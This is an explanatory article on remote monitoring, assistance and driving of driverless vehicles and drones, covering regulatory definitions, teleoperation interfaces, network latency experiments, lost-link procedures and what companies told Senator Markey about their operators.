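# Remote operators of driverless vehicles and drones, and how trust affects when they intervene

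## Remote operators and the vehicles they support

A remote operator monitors, advises or drives a vehicle from outside it. Driverless taxis, trucks and drones rely on remote operators because their software can handle nearly every street or flight but occasionally encounters a situation it cannot resolve. When operators step in depends partly on how much they trust the software, and partly on the picture on their screen and the time they have.

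In an ordinary case, a driverless taxi comes up behind a double-parked van that blocks its lane. The only way round crosses a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so the taxi stops and its software sends a request to an operations centre. A person there opens the live camera feeds, sees that the van is not about to move, and tells the taxi that it may go round. The taxi waits for a gap and passes the van, and the passenger may never learn that anyone helped.

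According to *Fleet response* (2024), published by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the person who answers a vehicle's request for help sees its exterior camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what it has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Most exchanges consist of a question and an answer, for example about which lane an unusual arrangement of cones closes. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of these situations without help. If the taxi stays stuck, a roadside crew may have to retrieve it by hand.

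### What the driving software does alone

The driving software, or automated driving system (ADS), is the equipment and code that perform the whole "dynamic driving task" for a sustained period. *Order to Adopt*, which contains the 2026 rules of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines this task to include steering, braking, accelerating, recognising and responding to objects and events on the road, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The task excludes choosing a destination or the waypoints of a route, so a dispatcher who sends a taxi to a different address is not driving it, even if the taxi turns left as a result.

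Engineers and regulators classify such systems on a scale from 0 to 5, set out in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). This edition is due for revision, but California's 2026 rules still follow it. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a person in the driver's seat constantly watches the road. At Level 3, the software does the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the software must also handle its own failures. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the scale, illustrated the difference between Levels 3 and 4 with the example of a fault on a bridge. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over on its own where the road has a shoulder, but it still needs a person because it can't be guaranteed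 to reach safety on a bridge without one.

A Level 4 vehicle has this ability only inside its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. A domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and without snow. Level 5 is Level 4 without such limits, and no robotaxi service works that way. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the software brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

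A "minimal-risk" stop still carries some risk. A car that stops in its own lane stays clear of oncoming traffic, but the car behind may hit it, and it may block a fire engine. This is why a Level 4 vehicle still has people on call, even though by definition it can reach a safe stop without them. They do much of their work after it has stopped.

### Monitoring, assisting and driving

Remote monitoring means watching one or more vehicles to notice when one needs help, without guiding or driving it. Services differ in how much they monitor. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle, but respond to requests from the software. According to the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, operators in Tesla's Austin pilot monitor the fleet and step in if a vehicle gets stuck, though the newsletter calls the details opaque.

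Remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice while its own software keeps steering, braking and accelerating. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) quotes the SAE standard's definition, which describes this help as "event-driven". When the software meets a situation it cannot manage, a person supplies what it needs to continue the trip.

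Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from a distance in real time. Under the SAE and California definitions, doing part of the driving task is enough. English courts have ruled similarly on people inside cars. *Remote Driving* (2023), a report to the British government by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a drunk man who released a parking brake and let the car roll 30 feet. The court held that he was driving, even though the steering was locked and the key was not in the ignition.

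Remote driving means that the operator steers the taxi past the double-parked van with a joystick, while remote assistance means that the operator sends an instruction and the taxi does the passing itself. These definitions get harder to apply as the operator's input becomes more detailed.

Remote assistance can be as simple as answering a yes/no question. In an example from the SAE standard, a vehicle stops because something in its lane looks too big to drive over, and a person looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that recognising objects is part of the driving task, which a Level 4 system has to perform by itself, so the person who identifies the bag has, strictly speaking, done a little of the driving. They still count this help as assistance. That seems right, because the vehicle is standing still, nobody has to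 answer within a second, and the software does all the driving that follows.

Proposing a path is harder to classify as advice rather than driving. In the most complex scenes, a Waymo agent can propose a route, such as one through a private driveway to make room for a truck on a narrow street, and the software may decline it or stop. The Academy of Robotics, a British company, drew the line between advice and remote driving here in its response to the Law Commission's consultation. It argued that a remotely driven vehicle always carries out the trajectory it receives, whereas advice is one more input for the software to process. Oxbotica, a developer of driving software, replied in effect that modern drivers do not command their cars directly either, because electronics sit between the pedal and the brake, and automatic emergency braking will overrule a driver who heads for a brick wall.

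The power to refuse therefore cannot be the only test of whether a remote operator is driving or assisting, and the Law Commission conceded that the boundary is a matter of fact and degree. It may help to consider whether the operator or the software has to detect a cyclist who appears halfway along a path the operator has drawn. The operator is assisting if the software has to do this, but driving if they have to do it themselves, whatever input device they use.

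A remote operator with a wheel and pedals is clearly a driver, but sources disagree about the vehicle's level of automation. Wendling told SAE International that a vehicle that needs a remote driver to get past a van in its way is Level 3. Bogdoll and colleagues hold that the system drops to Level 1 or 2 when recovery requires remote driving. Wendling seems to be classifying the vehicle's design, while Bogdoll's group seems to be classifying how it is operating at a given moment. Services also differ in whether their remote operators can drive. Changing Lanes reports that Zoox works much as Waymo does, while the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide employ operators who can drive.

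It can be difficult to decide when monitoring a vehicle counts as driving it. The Law Commission treats anyone who monitors "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as driving, and a failure to step in might amount to careless or dangerous driving. It widened its definition after Oxbotica described a system whose operator flags obstacles that the sensors have missed but cannot access the controls. Someone who watches the same screen to plan routes or look after passengers is not a driver.

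The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) also excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance. California's wording is looser and allows a remote assistant to alert the software that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, noted that when the fallback is just an emergency stop, advising it looks very much like pressing the brake.

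Whether a remote operator is classed as a driver or an assistant affects their criminal liability. A driver in England or Wales can face charges ranging from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving. An assistant can face far fewer charges, though in very serious cases these include gross negligence manslaughter. The Law Commission did not want an injured person's compensation to depend on this distinction.

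### The same roles in the air

Drone crews do comparable work. Some pilots fly by hand, as in remote driving, moving a stick and watching the aircraft or its camera view respond. Crews flew the American Predator this way, with stick, throttle and pedals. Other operators mark waypoints on a map, with a height for each, and the autopilot flies between them. Some aircraft fly themselves from take-off to landing while the operator supervises, watching for warnings and ordering the aircraft to hold, turn back or land if something looks wrong. The large Global Hawk works largely like this, and its operators use a keyboard and mouse.

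Waypoints resemble the path that a Waymo agent draws, but a simple autopilot flies to the place it receives even if a crane is in the way, so the operator has to notice obstacles. California's road rules do not count choosing waypoints as driving, though in the air that choice may be all that prevents a drone from hitting a hillside.

Aviation regulators mainly distinguish operations by whether the pilot can see the aircraft and whatever it might hit. British rules allow the pilot to use glasses but not binoculars. The Law Commission applied the same idea to cars. For example, a safety driver who follows a test vehicle in a second car, with a clear view of its back and sides, is driving beyond line of sight if they depend on a screen to see the road in front of it.

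The sharpest difference between drones and cars is that a drone in flight cannot simply stop. A fixed-wing drone needs forward speed to stay up, and a multirotor can hover only while its battery lasts. The fallback is therefore another manoeuvre, such as circling, returning to the launch point or landing, and someone must have chosen a suitable place for it. A driverless taxi's operator can often decide what to do while the vehicle is at rest, but a drone's operator has to decide while the aircraft is using energy and, often, still moving.

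When a drone has nobody aboard, its operator can give up the aircraft to protect people below. This is not an option for a robotaxi carrying a passenger, although the passenger can look out of the window and report what is there. The difference is one of degree, because robotaxis also travel empty between fares.

### Compared with a safety driver in the seat

Companies usually test driving software with a person at the wheel before removing that person. The California DMV expects this test driver to watch the surroundings, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the software reacts to the road, and to take over immediately when safety requires it (*Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026).

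A safety driver in the vehicle can feel acceleration, a side wind and the slight looseness of the steering wheel on ice, and can smell an engine fire. The Law Commission lists these among the things a remote driver may not sense. Depth is also hard to judge on a flat screen. Video and commands take time to travel, and a varying delay can trouble a driver more than a constant one.

Remote assistants also join later than safety drivers, who sit through the whole trip. An assistant may open a feed from a vehicle they have not seen before, on a street they do not know, with requests from other vehicles to handle next. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles. The rewind button helps, but using it takes time.

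Some respondents to the Law Commission also worried about detachment, because a remote driver who cannot be hurt might feel as if they were playing a video game. This is plausible, but respondents raised it as a concern rather than reporting a measured effect. Motion sickness also seemed a risk in theory, but developers told the Commission that it was rare in practice.

Remote operators also have some advantages over a person in the vehicle. Cameras can cover angles that a person in the seat would have to turn round to see, and staff in an operations centre have colleagues and supervisors nearby and can take proper breaks. The comparison also depends heavily on the operator's role. If a child runs out, a safety driver who sees it can brake, but a remote assistant who answers questions has no brake pedal, so the vehicle's own software has to respond.

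### From radio control to robotaxis

Nikola Tesla demonstrated a radio-controlled boat in 1898 but failed to sell the idea to the American military. On 5 August 1921, at the McCook air base in Ohio, the crew of an army truck drove a car by radio from 30 metres behind it. Remote operation then developed faster in aircraft. Britain flew radio-controlled target planes for gunnery practice in the 1930s, the Predator began flying surveillance missions over the Balkans in the mid-1990s, and satellite links later let crews in Nevada fly it over Afghanistan and Iraq. On the ground, remote driving came into use in mines, farms, ports and warehouses, away from the public and often in places where few people wanted to sit in the cab.

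Remote operation came to public roads later. In 2020 the American road-safety regulator exempted a delivery vehicle built by Nuro from certain standards, and accepted a remote operator in place of a driver when judging whether the vehicle complied. In December 2022 Hamburg gave the German company Vay a permit to drive cars remotely in one district with no safety driver inside. Vay started with remote driving and plans to add automation gradually, whereas Waymo's service, which was giving over 400,000 rides a week by 2026, does not rely on remote drivers.

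The earlier California Code of Regulations recognised a single "remote operator", who monitored the vehicle, could talk to its occupants and might also be able to drive it. The state approved its replacement on 28 April 2026, the date of the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new rules define the remote assistant and the remote driver separately. The DMV aligned both definitions with SAE's after companies objected that its draft did not match the industry's standards for either job.

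## How an operator guides or drives a vehicle from a distance

Remote assistance and remote driving sessions begin and end in much the same way, but in between they differ in what the operator sends to the vehicle and how quickly it has to arrive.

### One session, step by step

Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, found no published description of the whole sequence, so they asked nine people with at least a year's experience in the field to describe it, five for remote driving and four for remote assistance. Their accounts fit the case of the taxi stuck behind a double-parked van fairly well.

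Some remote sessions start because a driverless taxi's software cannot find a path that its rules allow, and others because it has misread the scene, for example by taking a patch of glare for an obstacle. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) draws on an analysis of 2,629 disengagements of driving software during Californian tests, nearly all in 2021. Object detection accounted for 708 of them and path planning for 669. Actuator faults and general software failures caused another 272, and no instruction from an operator would have got those cars moving.

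The taxi comes to a safe stop and sends a notification with live video and usually a map, the objects the software has detected and the reason for the request. Video takes up nearly all of the connection. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) puts the minimum for remote driving at 3 megabits per second from the vehicle, enough for three low-resolution cameras. Steering commands to the vehicle need only 0.25 megabits per second. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) gives an average of 3 to 8 megabits per second over the LTE mobile network, so the vehicle has to compress its video heavily.

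A small centre can list requests and let the next free operator open one. For larger centres, *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal in which a coordinator tracks every incident while some colleagues drive single vehicles and others look after a fleet. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on letters to seven American companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their operators step in.

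After connecting, the operator tries to work out what is going on. Wolf and Diermeyer had two groups of experts, one for remote driving and one for remote assistance, rate 57 kinds of information that a screen might show. Both groups wanted the video, the vehicle's speed and a clear sign of who was in control. The remote-driving group also called the steering angle, the turn signals and the sound outside the car necessary, while the assistance group gave more weight to the map and route. With only four or five people in each group, small differences mean little. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) had 18 people help simulated vehicles past obstacles, then asked them a similar question. The participants rated the front view 7 out of 7 for relevance and the map 1.7, probably because the rest of the route didn't affect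 their task.

Extra information may also slow people down. Wolf and Diermeyer had 36 people guide a vehicle through a set of photographs, once with a full display throughout and once with a display that hid some items while the car drove itself. The average time fell from 76.7 seconds with the full display to 64.8 seconds with the reduced one. But everyone used the reduced display second, in the same scenario, so practice could explain some or all of the gain.

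Once the operator understands the scene, they send a command. To get past the van, they might mark a few points around it, review the resulting path and confirm it. The software compares the path with what the vehicle's sensors detect, then follows it, adjusts it or requests help again. This check can catch an operator's careless mistake before the vehicle acts on it, though it can also fail.

The operator watches the taxi pass the van. In remote assistance, the software checks whether the taxi has rejoined its planned route and then continues on its own, sometimes from a point the operator marked in advance. A remote driver instead brings the car to a safe state and requests automated driving, and the software must confirm that it can handle the driving before it takes over. One expert stressed that the vehicle has to signal to the operator when self-driving is available again, since a person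 watching a video feed has no other way of knowing.

### From answering a question to direct driving

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods of remote control by how much of the perceiving, planning and vehicle control the human takes over from the software.

An operator takes over the least when answering a question, such as whether a van is parked. The answer is short, and a one-second delay makes the passenger of a stopped taxi wait one second longer, provided that the street has not changed in the meantime. The operator needs a clear picture and time to look at it.

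In perception modification, the operator corrects the software's picture of the street. They see the detected objects with the video laid over them, and outline whatever the software has misjudged. If a cloud of steam appears as a solid object, the operator marks the area as free and the software plans a path through it. The operator could also add the oncoming lane beside the van to the area where the taxi may drive. The link has to carry both the software's picture and the video, but a short delay does little harm. The operator has to learn to read the software's picture, and if they erase a real obstacle by mistake, the planning software may no longer account for it.

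An operator can also choose between paths that the software suggests. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, built a version of this in simulation. When the vehicle is stuck, it temporarily considers places it would normally avoid, such as bus lanes, parking spaces and pavements, and it considers crossing a solid line. It then gives each stretch of a possible route a cost:

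c = w₁d + w₂/p

Here d is the length of the stretch and p is the preference, meaning how acceptable the designers consider driving there. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 10, a 60-metre stretch of bus lane with a preference of 5 comes to 60 + 2 = 62, while a 55-metre stretch of pavement with a preference of 1 comes to 55 + 10 = 65. The software recommends the bus lane because its total is lower, even though it is longer.

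The operator sees up to three routes, each labelled with the rule it would break, and picks one. The vehicle checks the choice and remains responsible for driving safely. A bad ranking can still produce odd suggestions. The prototype ranked driving on the pavement above crossing a solid line, so behind the double-parked van it might first recommend mounting the kerb. The operator can pick another route, but only from those the software has found. This method places little demand on the operator or the link because it relies heavily on the software, which must still perceive the scene and plan properly.

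With waypoint guidance, the operator clicks points on a map or camera image. The software connects them into a path and may leave that path to avoid an obstacle. Because the vehicle handles the moment-to-moment driving, this method works well despite signal delay. However, the vehicle may reach the last point before the operator has added another, which leads to stop-and-go driving.

Trajectory guidance adds a speed to each part of the path, and the vehicle follows both strictly. The operator does all the perceiving and planning, including noticing an oncoming cyclist. In one early system, the operator sent the trajectory a few metres at a time, and the car stopped at the end of each section unless it had received the next. A later version turned every movement of a steering wheel and pedals into a short trajectory ending in a standstill, so the car already had instructions to stop if the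 connection broke.

In shared control, the operator steers and brakes with a wheel and pedals while the software checks for possible collisions. If the operator turns too early and would clip a van, the software changes the command. The link must carry continuous video and commands, and the operator has to understand why the car sometimes departs from their commands. The software's perception also has to be working. If it misclassifies steam as a wall, it may prevent the operator from driving through.

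Direct control removes that protection. The vehicle sends video to the operator and carries out the steering, accelerator and brake commands it receives. This works even when the software can neither perceive nor plan, but it depends on the connection more than other methods do and demands the operator's full attention. Engineers have tried to compensate for the delay with displays that predict where the car will be when a command reaches it.

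### What comparisons of the methods found

Brecht and colleagues showed eight specialists five simulated problems and asked them to rate six of these methods, leaving out simple questions. The specialists ranked direct control worst for speed, mental demand, risk from human error and resistance to network trouble, but best for controllability, meaning how well an operator can judge a situation and act on it. They ranked perception modification best for speed, mental demand and resistance to network trouble, but worst for controllability.

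The specialists' preferences also depended on the problem. In a scenario much like the van example, where a parked vehicle blocked a lane beside a solid centre line, they ranked perception modification and choosing a path joint first and direct control fifth. For a left turn through heavy oncoming traffic, they favoured shared control, and half of them thought perception modification could not solve the problem. Shared control ranked first overall because it could handle the widest range of cases. The specialists based these opinions on descriptions and videos, and none of them operated a vehicle for the ranking.

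In an experiment presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, Colley and colleagues tested three ways of guiding vehicles through simulated roadworks: choosing a suggested path, clicking waypoints and drawing a line with the mouse. The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and new to remote control. They dealt with between one and four requests at once, and each round lasted 120 seconds.

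Choosing a suggested path was clearly the best method. Its workload averaged 6.1 on a 20-point scale, compared with 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. Its usability score was 82 out of 100, compared with 65 and 58. Participants also left the fewest vehicles waiting with this method, and drawing fell furthest behind when four requests arrived together. Suggested paths also did best on the satisfaction scale, where a lower number is better, although the paper's abstract describes this result as lower satisfaction.

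Suggested paths did best partly because of the test's design. At the starting zoom, a participant needed at least three inputs to get a vehicle through with suggested paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawing. At least one suggested path was also always correct. A real vehicle that needs help may have no good path to suggest, so Colley and colleagues recommend waypoints as a backup.

Waypoints fared worse in the KIT experiment. Its 18 participants, aged 19 to 35, watched recordings of six real driving situations and solved each one with three methods, using a pen on a touchscreen. They classified an obstacle as free, static or moving; drew a path round it; and tapped waypoints. Classifying took 28 seconds on average, drawing 34 and waypoints 36, but times varied so much between people that these differences were not statistically significant. Classifying produced the lowest workload,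 at 5.0 on a 21-point scale, compared with 6.9 for drawing and 6.2 for waypoints. Participants liked waypoints least and found drawing more usable, so Nick and colleagues suggest dropping waypoints.

The equipment may explain much of this disagreement. Dragging a mouse along 600 metres of roadworks while other vehicles wait is more tedious than drawing one short line with a pen. In the KIT test, no vehicle drove the path that a participant entered, so a wobbly line had no consequences. Both experiments called drawing a path "trajectory guidance", but neither tested it in the strict sense described above, because participants didn't set speeds and the vehicle in the CHI simulation still avoided collisions. Both results are better evidence about ways of entering a path than about handing the driving task to a human.

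### How far a car travels during the delay

Latency delays both the video reaching a remote driver and the commands returning to the vehicle. Suppose the video takes 300 milliseconds to arrive and the command takes 80. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5.3 metres during the combined delay. If the driver needs one second to notice a child and press the brake, the car travels another 13.9 metres before it begins to slow.

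At 10 mph (16 km/h), a car travels 1.7 metres during the same delay and another 4.5 metres during a one-second reaction. This is the main reason for keeping remotely driven cars slow.

The 300 and 80 ms in this example are Motional's figures for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected them with those of other companies in early 2026:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
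|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | not stated |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | not stated |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | not stated |
| Zoox | not stated | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla provided neither figure. Waymo describes its numbers as medians, so half of its messages take longer. The companies may also have measured different things, for example by including or leaving out the time needed to compress and display the video.

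Markey's staff present these figures alongside a warning that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. They cite a 2019 experiment led by Stefan Neumeier. His doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (2023), describes the experiment more fully. In it, 28 people used a wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car around pylons, along a winding road and into a parking space. Neumeier added 0, 150 or 300 ms of delay in each direction. The condition labelled 300 ms therefore had a round-trip delay of 600 ms, plus about 67 ms from the equipment.

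With the longer delay, people on the pylon course wandered more within their lane and left it more often, and their typical speed fell from 20 to 15 km/h. The shorter delay, a round trip of 300 ms, also slowed them on this course and made them turn the wheel further, but it affected them less on the winding road. They parked about equally well at every delay. Neumeier concluded that a round trip below 300 ms is short enough for trained operators.

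The experiment supports the claim that delay makes direct driving worse, and that on a demanding course this can begin at a round trip of about 300 ms. This is narrower than the warning, because the published results cover steering, speed and workload, not how much more likely a crash becomes. Waymo's 150 ms is a one-way figure, so it is not directly comparable with the 300 ms round trip. If commands take as long as video, Waymo's round trip is 300 ms from its American centres and 500 ms from those abroad.

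The 300 ms figure applies to remote driving. Markey's staff acknowledge that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, and the senator's office has announced plans for legislation to set standards for it. In the KIT experiment, people took around half a minute to give a vehicle an instruction, more than a hundred times Waymo's delay from abroad. A pedestrian therefore has far more time to step into the vehicle's path while the operator is thinking than while the signal is travelling. The instruction can be out of date when it arrives, so the vehicle has to check it against current conditions on the street.

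Other driving experiments also found that delays of a few hundred milliseconds cause problems, but they did not agree on a single limit. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), operators of a small mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 ms. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people in a car simulator that already took 413 ms to show the result of a steering movement before they added any delay. Adding 300 ms instead of 100 ms made people correct their steering more often. Their crash rate was also 2.3 times as high, but with so few crashes, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 30 per cent to a more than sevenfold increase.

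Video quality also mattered in that experiment. With 300 ms of added delay and reasonably good video, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition, but the researchers could not show this with poor video. They also report a faster heartbeat under delay, but their table shows longer gaps between heartbeats, which would mean a slower heartbeat. That result is hard to use because of this contradiction.

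Even on a fast network, there is some delay because the car's steering takes time to respond. During a road test in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the network and steering system together took up to 750 ms to carry out a command. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h.

Tesla's operators can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph, which the company calls a last resort. Waymo's more restricted tool lets staff prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to clear a traffic lane. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the company's US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle. Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that it had used the prompt in training but never in commercial service on the road. At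 2 mph, a vehicle travels 34 centimetres during a 380 ms delay.

### Satellite delay and lost links

Large drones controlled through a geostationary satellite face a delay that no improvement in the network will remove. The satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a radio signal at the speed of light needs at least 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. The video makes this trip to reach the pilot, and the pilot's command makes it again to reach the drone, which takes almost half a second in total. An aircraft approaching a runway at 130 km/h covers about 17 metres in that time. Compression, encryption and display add further delay.

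The American air force dealt with this by having a crew near the runway fly the Predator's take-offs and landings over a direct radio link, while a crew in Nevada flew the rest of the mission by satellite. The delay matters much less when an autopilot flies the aircraft, as on the Global Hawk. Satellites in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, also avoid most of the delay, but the connection must pass from one satellite to another as they move.

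A link can also fail completely. Several companies that replied to Markey design their cars to stop safely, usually at the roadside, if the car cannot reach an operator in time. A car under direct control also needs a stopping path planned in advance, because its operator may be the only one watching the road. One proposed display shows the operator the strip of road the car would cover if the connection failed at that moment, so that the operator can keep it clear.

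A drone that loses its link to the operator may still fly normally, but it cannot receive commands, so it follows a procedure that the crew programmed beforehand. Typically it waits briefly for the signal to return, and may climb to improve reception. If the link does not return, the drone flies to a chosen point and circles, then returns to land. Some crews also choose an empty area where the aircraft can end its flight if it cannot reach a runway.

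Air traffic controllers also need to know this plan, since they cannot instruct an aircraft whose pilot has lost contact with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reserves transponder code 7400 for uncrewed aircraft in this situation. When the code appears on their display, controllers know to expect the programmed route and keep other traffic away from it.

The crew also has to keep the plan up to date during the flight, because a direct route home that is safe just after take-off may cross a ridge an hour later. Many small camera drones return to their launch point at a preset height when the signal fails, and the pilot has to set that height above anything in the way.

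## When an operator is expected to intervene

A lost link is one of several reasons a remote operator may have to intervene. The vehicle may send a request, or the operator may notice a problem unprompted. A rule or procedure may also require action, for example after a crash or when a police officer gives an instruction. What the operator can fairly be expected to do depends on which of these applies.

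### Requests, observation and procedures

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its staff respond to requests from a truck, for instance at an unusual road closure. Their duty starts when the request arrives, and until then they have no particular reason to look at that truck. They then have to understand the scene and give a sound answer. If nobody answers, the truck should perform a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, so a slow answer should delay the truck without endangering anyone.

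An operator who has to notice problems unprompted has a harder job. They must keep watching while nothing happens, know what the vehicle should be doing, and recognise a mistake early enough to act. A test driver behind the wheel has this duty, and so does a remote driver while driving.

Procedures determine whether an operator should act, but often not how. If a police officer orders a taxi to stay where it is, the operator keeps it there, even if they believe the software could drive away safely. After a collision, Waymo's software alerts staff so they can confirm it, but the car pulls over whether or not they respond. The company's Event Response Team then talks to the police and the passenger, and arranges towing.

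Whether an operator must watch for problems or only answer requests matters most when the software fails to detect its own error. For example, a taxi might mistake freshly poured concrete for ordinary road and drive into it without requesting help. Nobody could reasonably blame an assistant who only answers requests, because they would probably be looking at another vehicle's cameras, or at none. Someone assigned to watch that taxi might catch the mistake.

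An operator's duty is less clear once a session is open. An assistant who opens the cameras to answer a question about a parked van might see a child standing beside it, whom the software may not have detected. The assistant arguably has a duty to take the child into account, even though the question was about the van.

If the software decides when to call for help, an operator's trust can do harm by affecting the answer they give, but it doesn't affect whether anyone looks. If the operator has to notice problems, trust can also do harm by affecting how closely they watch.

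### Situations that call for a person

In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a study for the British trial programme Project Endeavour, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) expected that people would still be needed when a system fails, when a vehicle meets conditions outside its operational design domain, and when passengers need support. Developers may never manage to list every rare situation in advance, so a remote operator would also help with unforeseen ones.

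Test vehicles in Britain at the time carried a safety driver and a test assistant, who both continually monitored the surroundings and the vehicle's displays. The government's code for trials allowed a company to remove the safety driver if it could show that a remote operator had the same level of oversight. The remote operator then took on the safety driver's duty to notice problems, and could not meet it by merely waiting for requests.

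Several groups have tried to list the situations more systematically. *A Helping Human Hand* (2022), from the German Aerospace Center, contains 74 cases from public transport, based on control-centre observations, interviews and trials. *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* draws on interviews with 14 specialists in remote operation. Such specialists may know only some of the situations, though, because they often work on fixed routes and at fixed times.

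Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, therefore asked people who manage ordinary traffic. They interviewed 13 local safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre (NEC) in Birmingham, the site of a driverless shuttle project. The experts had three to nine years' experience there and came from traffic safety, bus driving, event management and marshalling. In two sessions of about an hour, they described events that might cause problems for the shuttle, wrote them on sticky notes and placed these on a map of its route.

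The interviews produced 105 scenarios, which the researchers sorted by what causes the trouble. It could be an animal, an object, another road user or the venue's own staff. They also judged whether the software would find it hard to perceive the situation, to manoeuvre through it or to decide what to do:

| What would be difficult for the software | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three | 18 | Not given here |
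| Perceiving and manoeuvring | 42 | A roll of carpet lies in the road |
| Perceiving and deciding | 15 | Staff send a traffic queue through the car parks |
| Manoeuvring and deciding | 2 | Not given here |
| All three | 28 | A forklift drives against the traffic |

The paper's text gives 14 scenarios in the first group, but its breakdown gives 18, and the scenarios add up to 105 only with 18.

The scenarios differ a good deal in what would start an intervention, though Medojevic and colleagues did not sort them that way. The roll of carpet gives a shuttle time to stop and send a request. If a stag jumps a fence and dashes onto the road, the shuttle will have hit or missed it before a remote operator can open the video, so the software has to deal with the stag alone and the operator becomes useful only afterwards.

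The venue's staff reverse traffic flows and open or close routes to suit an event, and the arrival of a member of the royal family at Birmingham Airport can suspend all transport. There may be nothing on the road from which the shuttle could detect these changes. The control centre has no direct channel to the vehicles, so someone has to receive the instruction and act on it, even if the software calculates high confidence that the shuttle can continue.

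Perception was at least part of the difficulty in 92 of the 105 scenarios. This is a weakness for any service that relies on the vehicle to request help, because software that has failed to detect a barrier may not send a request. However, Medojevic and colleagues predicted which situations would be difficult for the software and did not test it. The numbers also don't show how common the situations are, since a rare stag and an everyday delivery box can each count as one scenario. A remote operator may also be unable to handle a situation that the software can't.

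The typical request also changes as the software improves. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6 per cent by March 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as when Waymo's staff check whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning.

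### What companies ask their operators to watch

The seven companies that replied to Markey described the start of an intervention in broadly similar terms, but differed in what they told him about monitoring:

| Company | What starts an intervention | What staff monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | A trigger from the truck | Not stated |
| May Mobility | A choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, which staff approve or suggest | Not stated |
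| Motional | A request, usually with a proposed plan | The connection to each vehicle |
| Nuro | Uncertainty or an unusual situation | Staff "supervise" vehicles, without further detail |
| Tesla | A request from the car or a rider | The queue of requests |
| Waymo | A request from the car | No vehicle continuously |
| Zoox | A request from the car | The fleet |

Waymo's remote assistants only answer requests. The company told Markey that the software may contact them even when it could confidently proceed, and that an answer takes seconds on average. The assistant then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any vehicle. Waymo also said that requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time.

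Tesla described a similar arrangement in its reply to Markey. Its operators watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns each connection. This is hard to reconcile with Changing Lanes, which described Tesla's Austin staff monitoring the fleet and stepping in when a car got stuck. The practice may have changed, or different employees may monitor the fleet.

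Tesla uses remote driving as a last resort, after steps such as nudging the car forward or rebooting a system. The company told Markey in one account that an operator can take control at 2 mph or less, and in another that the car must be stationary. Either way, remote driving is for recovering a car that has stopped or nearly stopped, and an operator could not use it to prevent a crash at normal speed.

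Zoox told Markey that its staff monitor its robotaxis, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Both statements could be true if the staff watch something like a map of the fleet. Such a map would let someone notice that a taxi had stood still for ten minutes, but not that it was about to run a red light. A company's claim that it monitors its vehicles therefore doesn't establish that anyone is watching the road.

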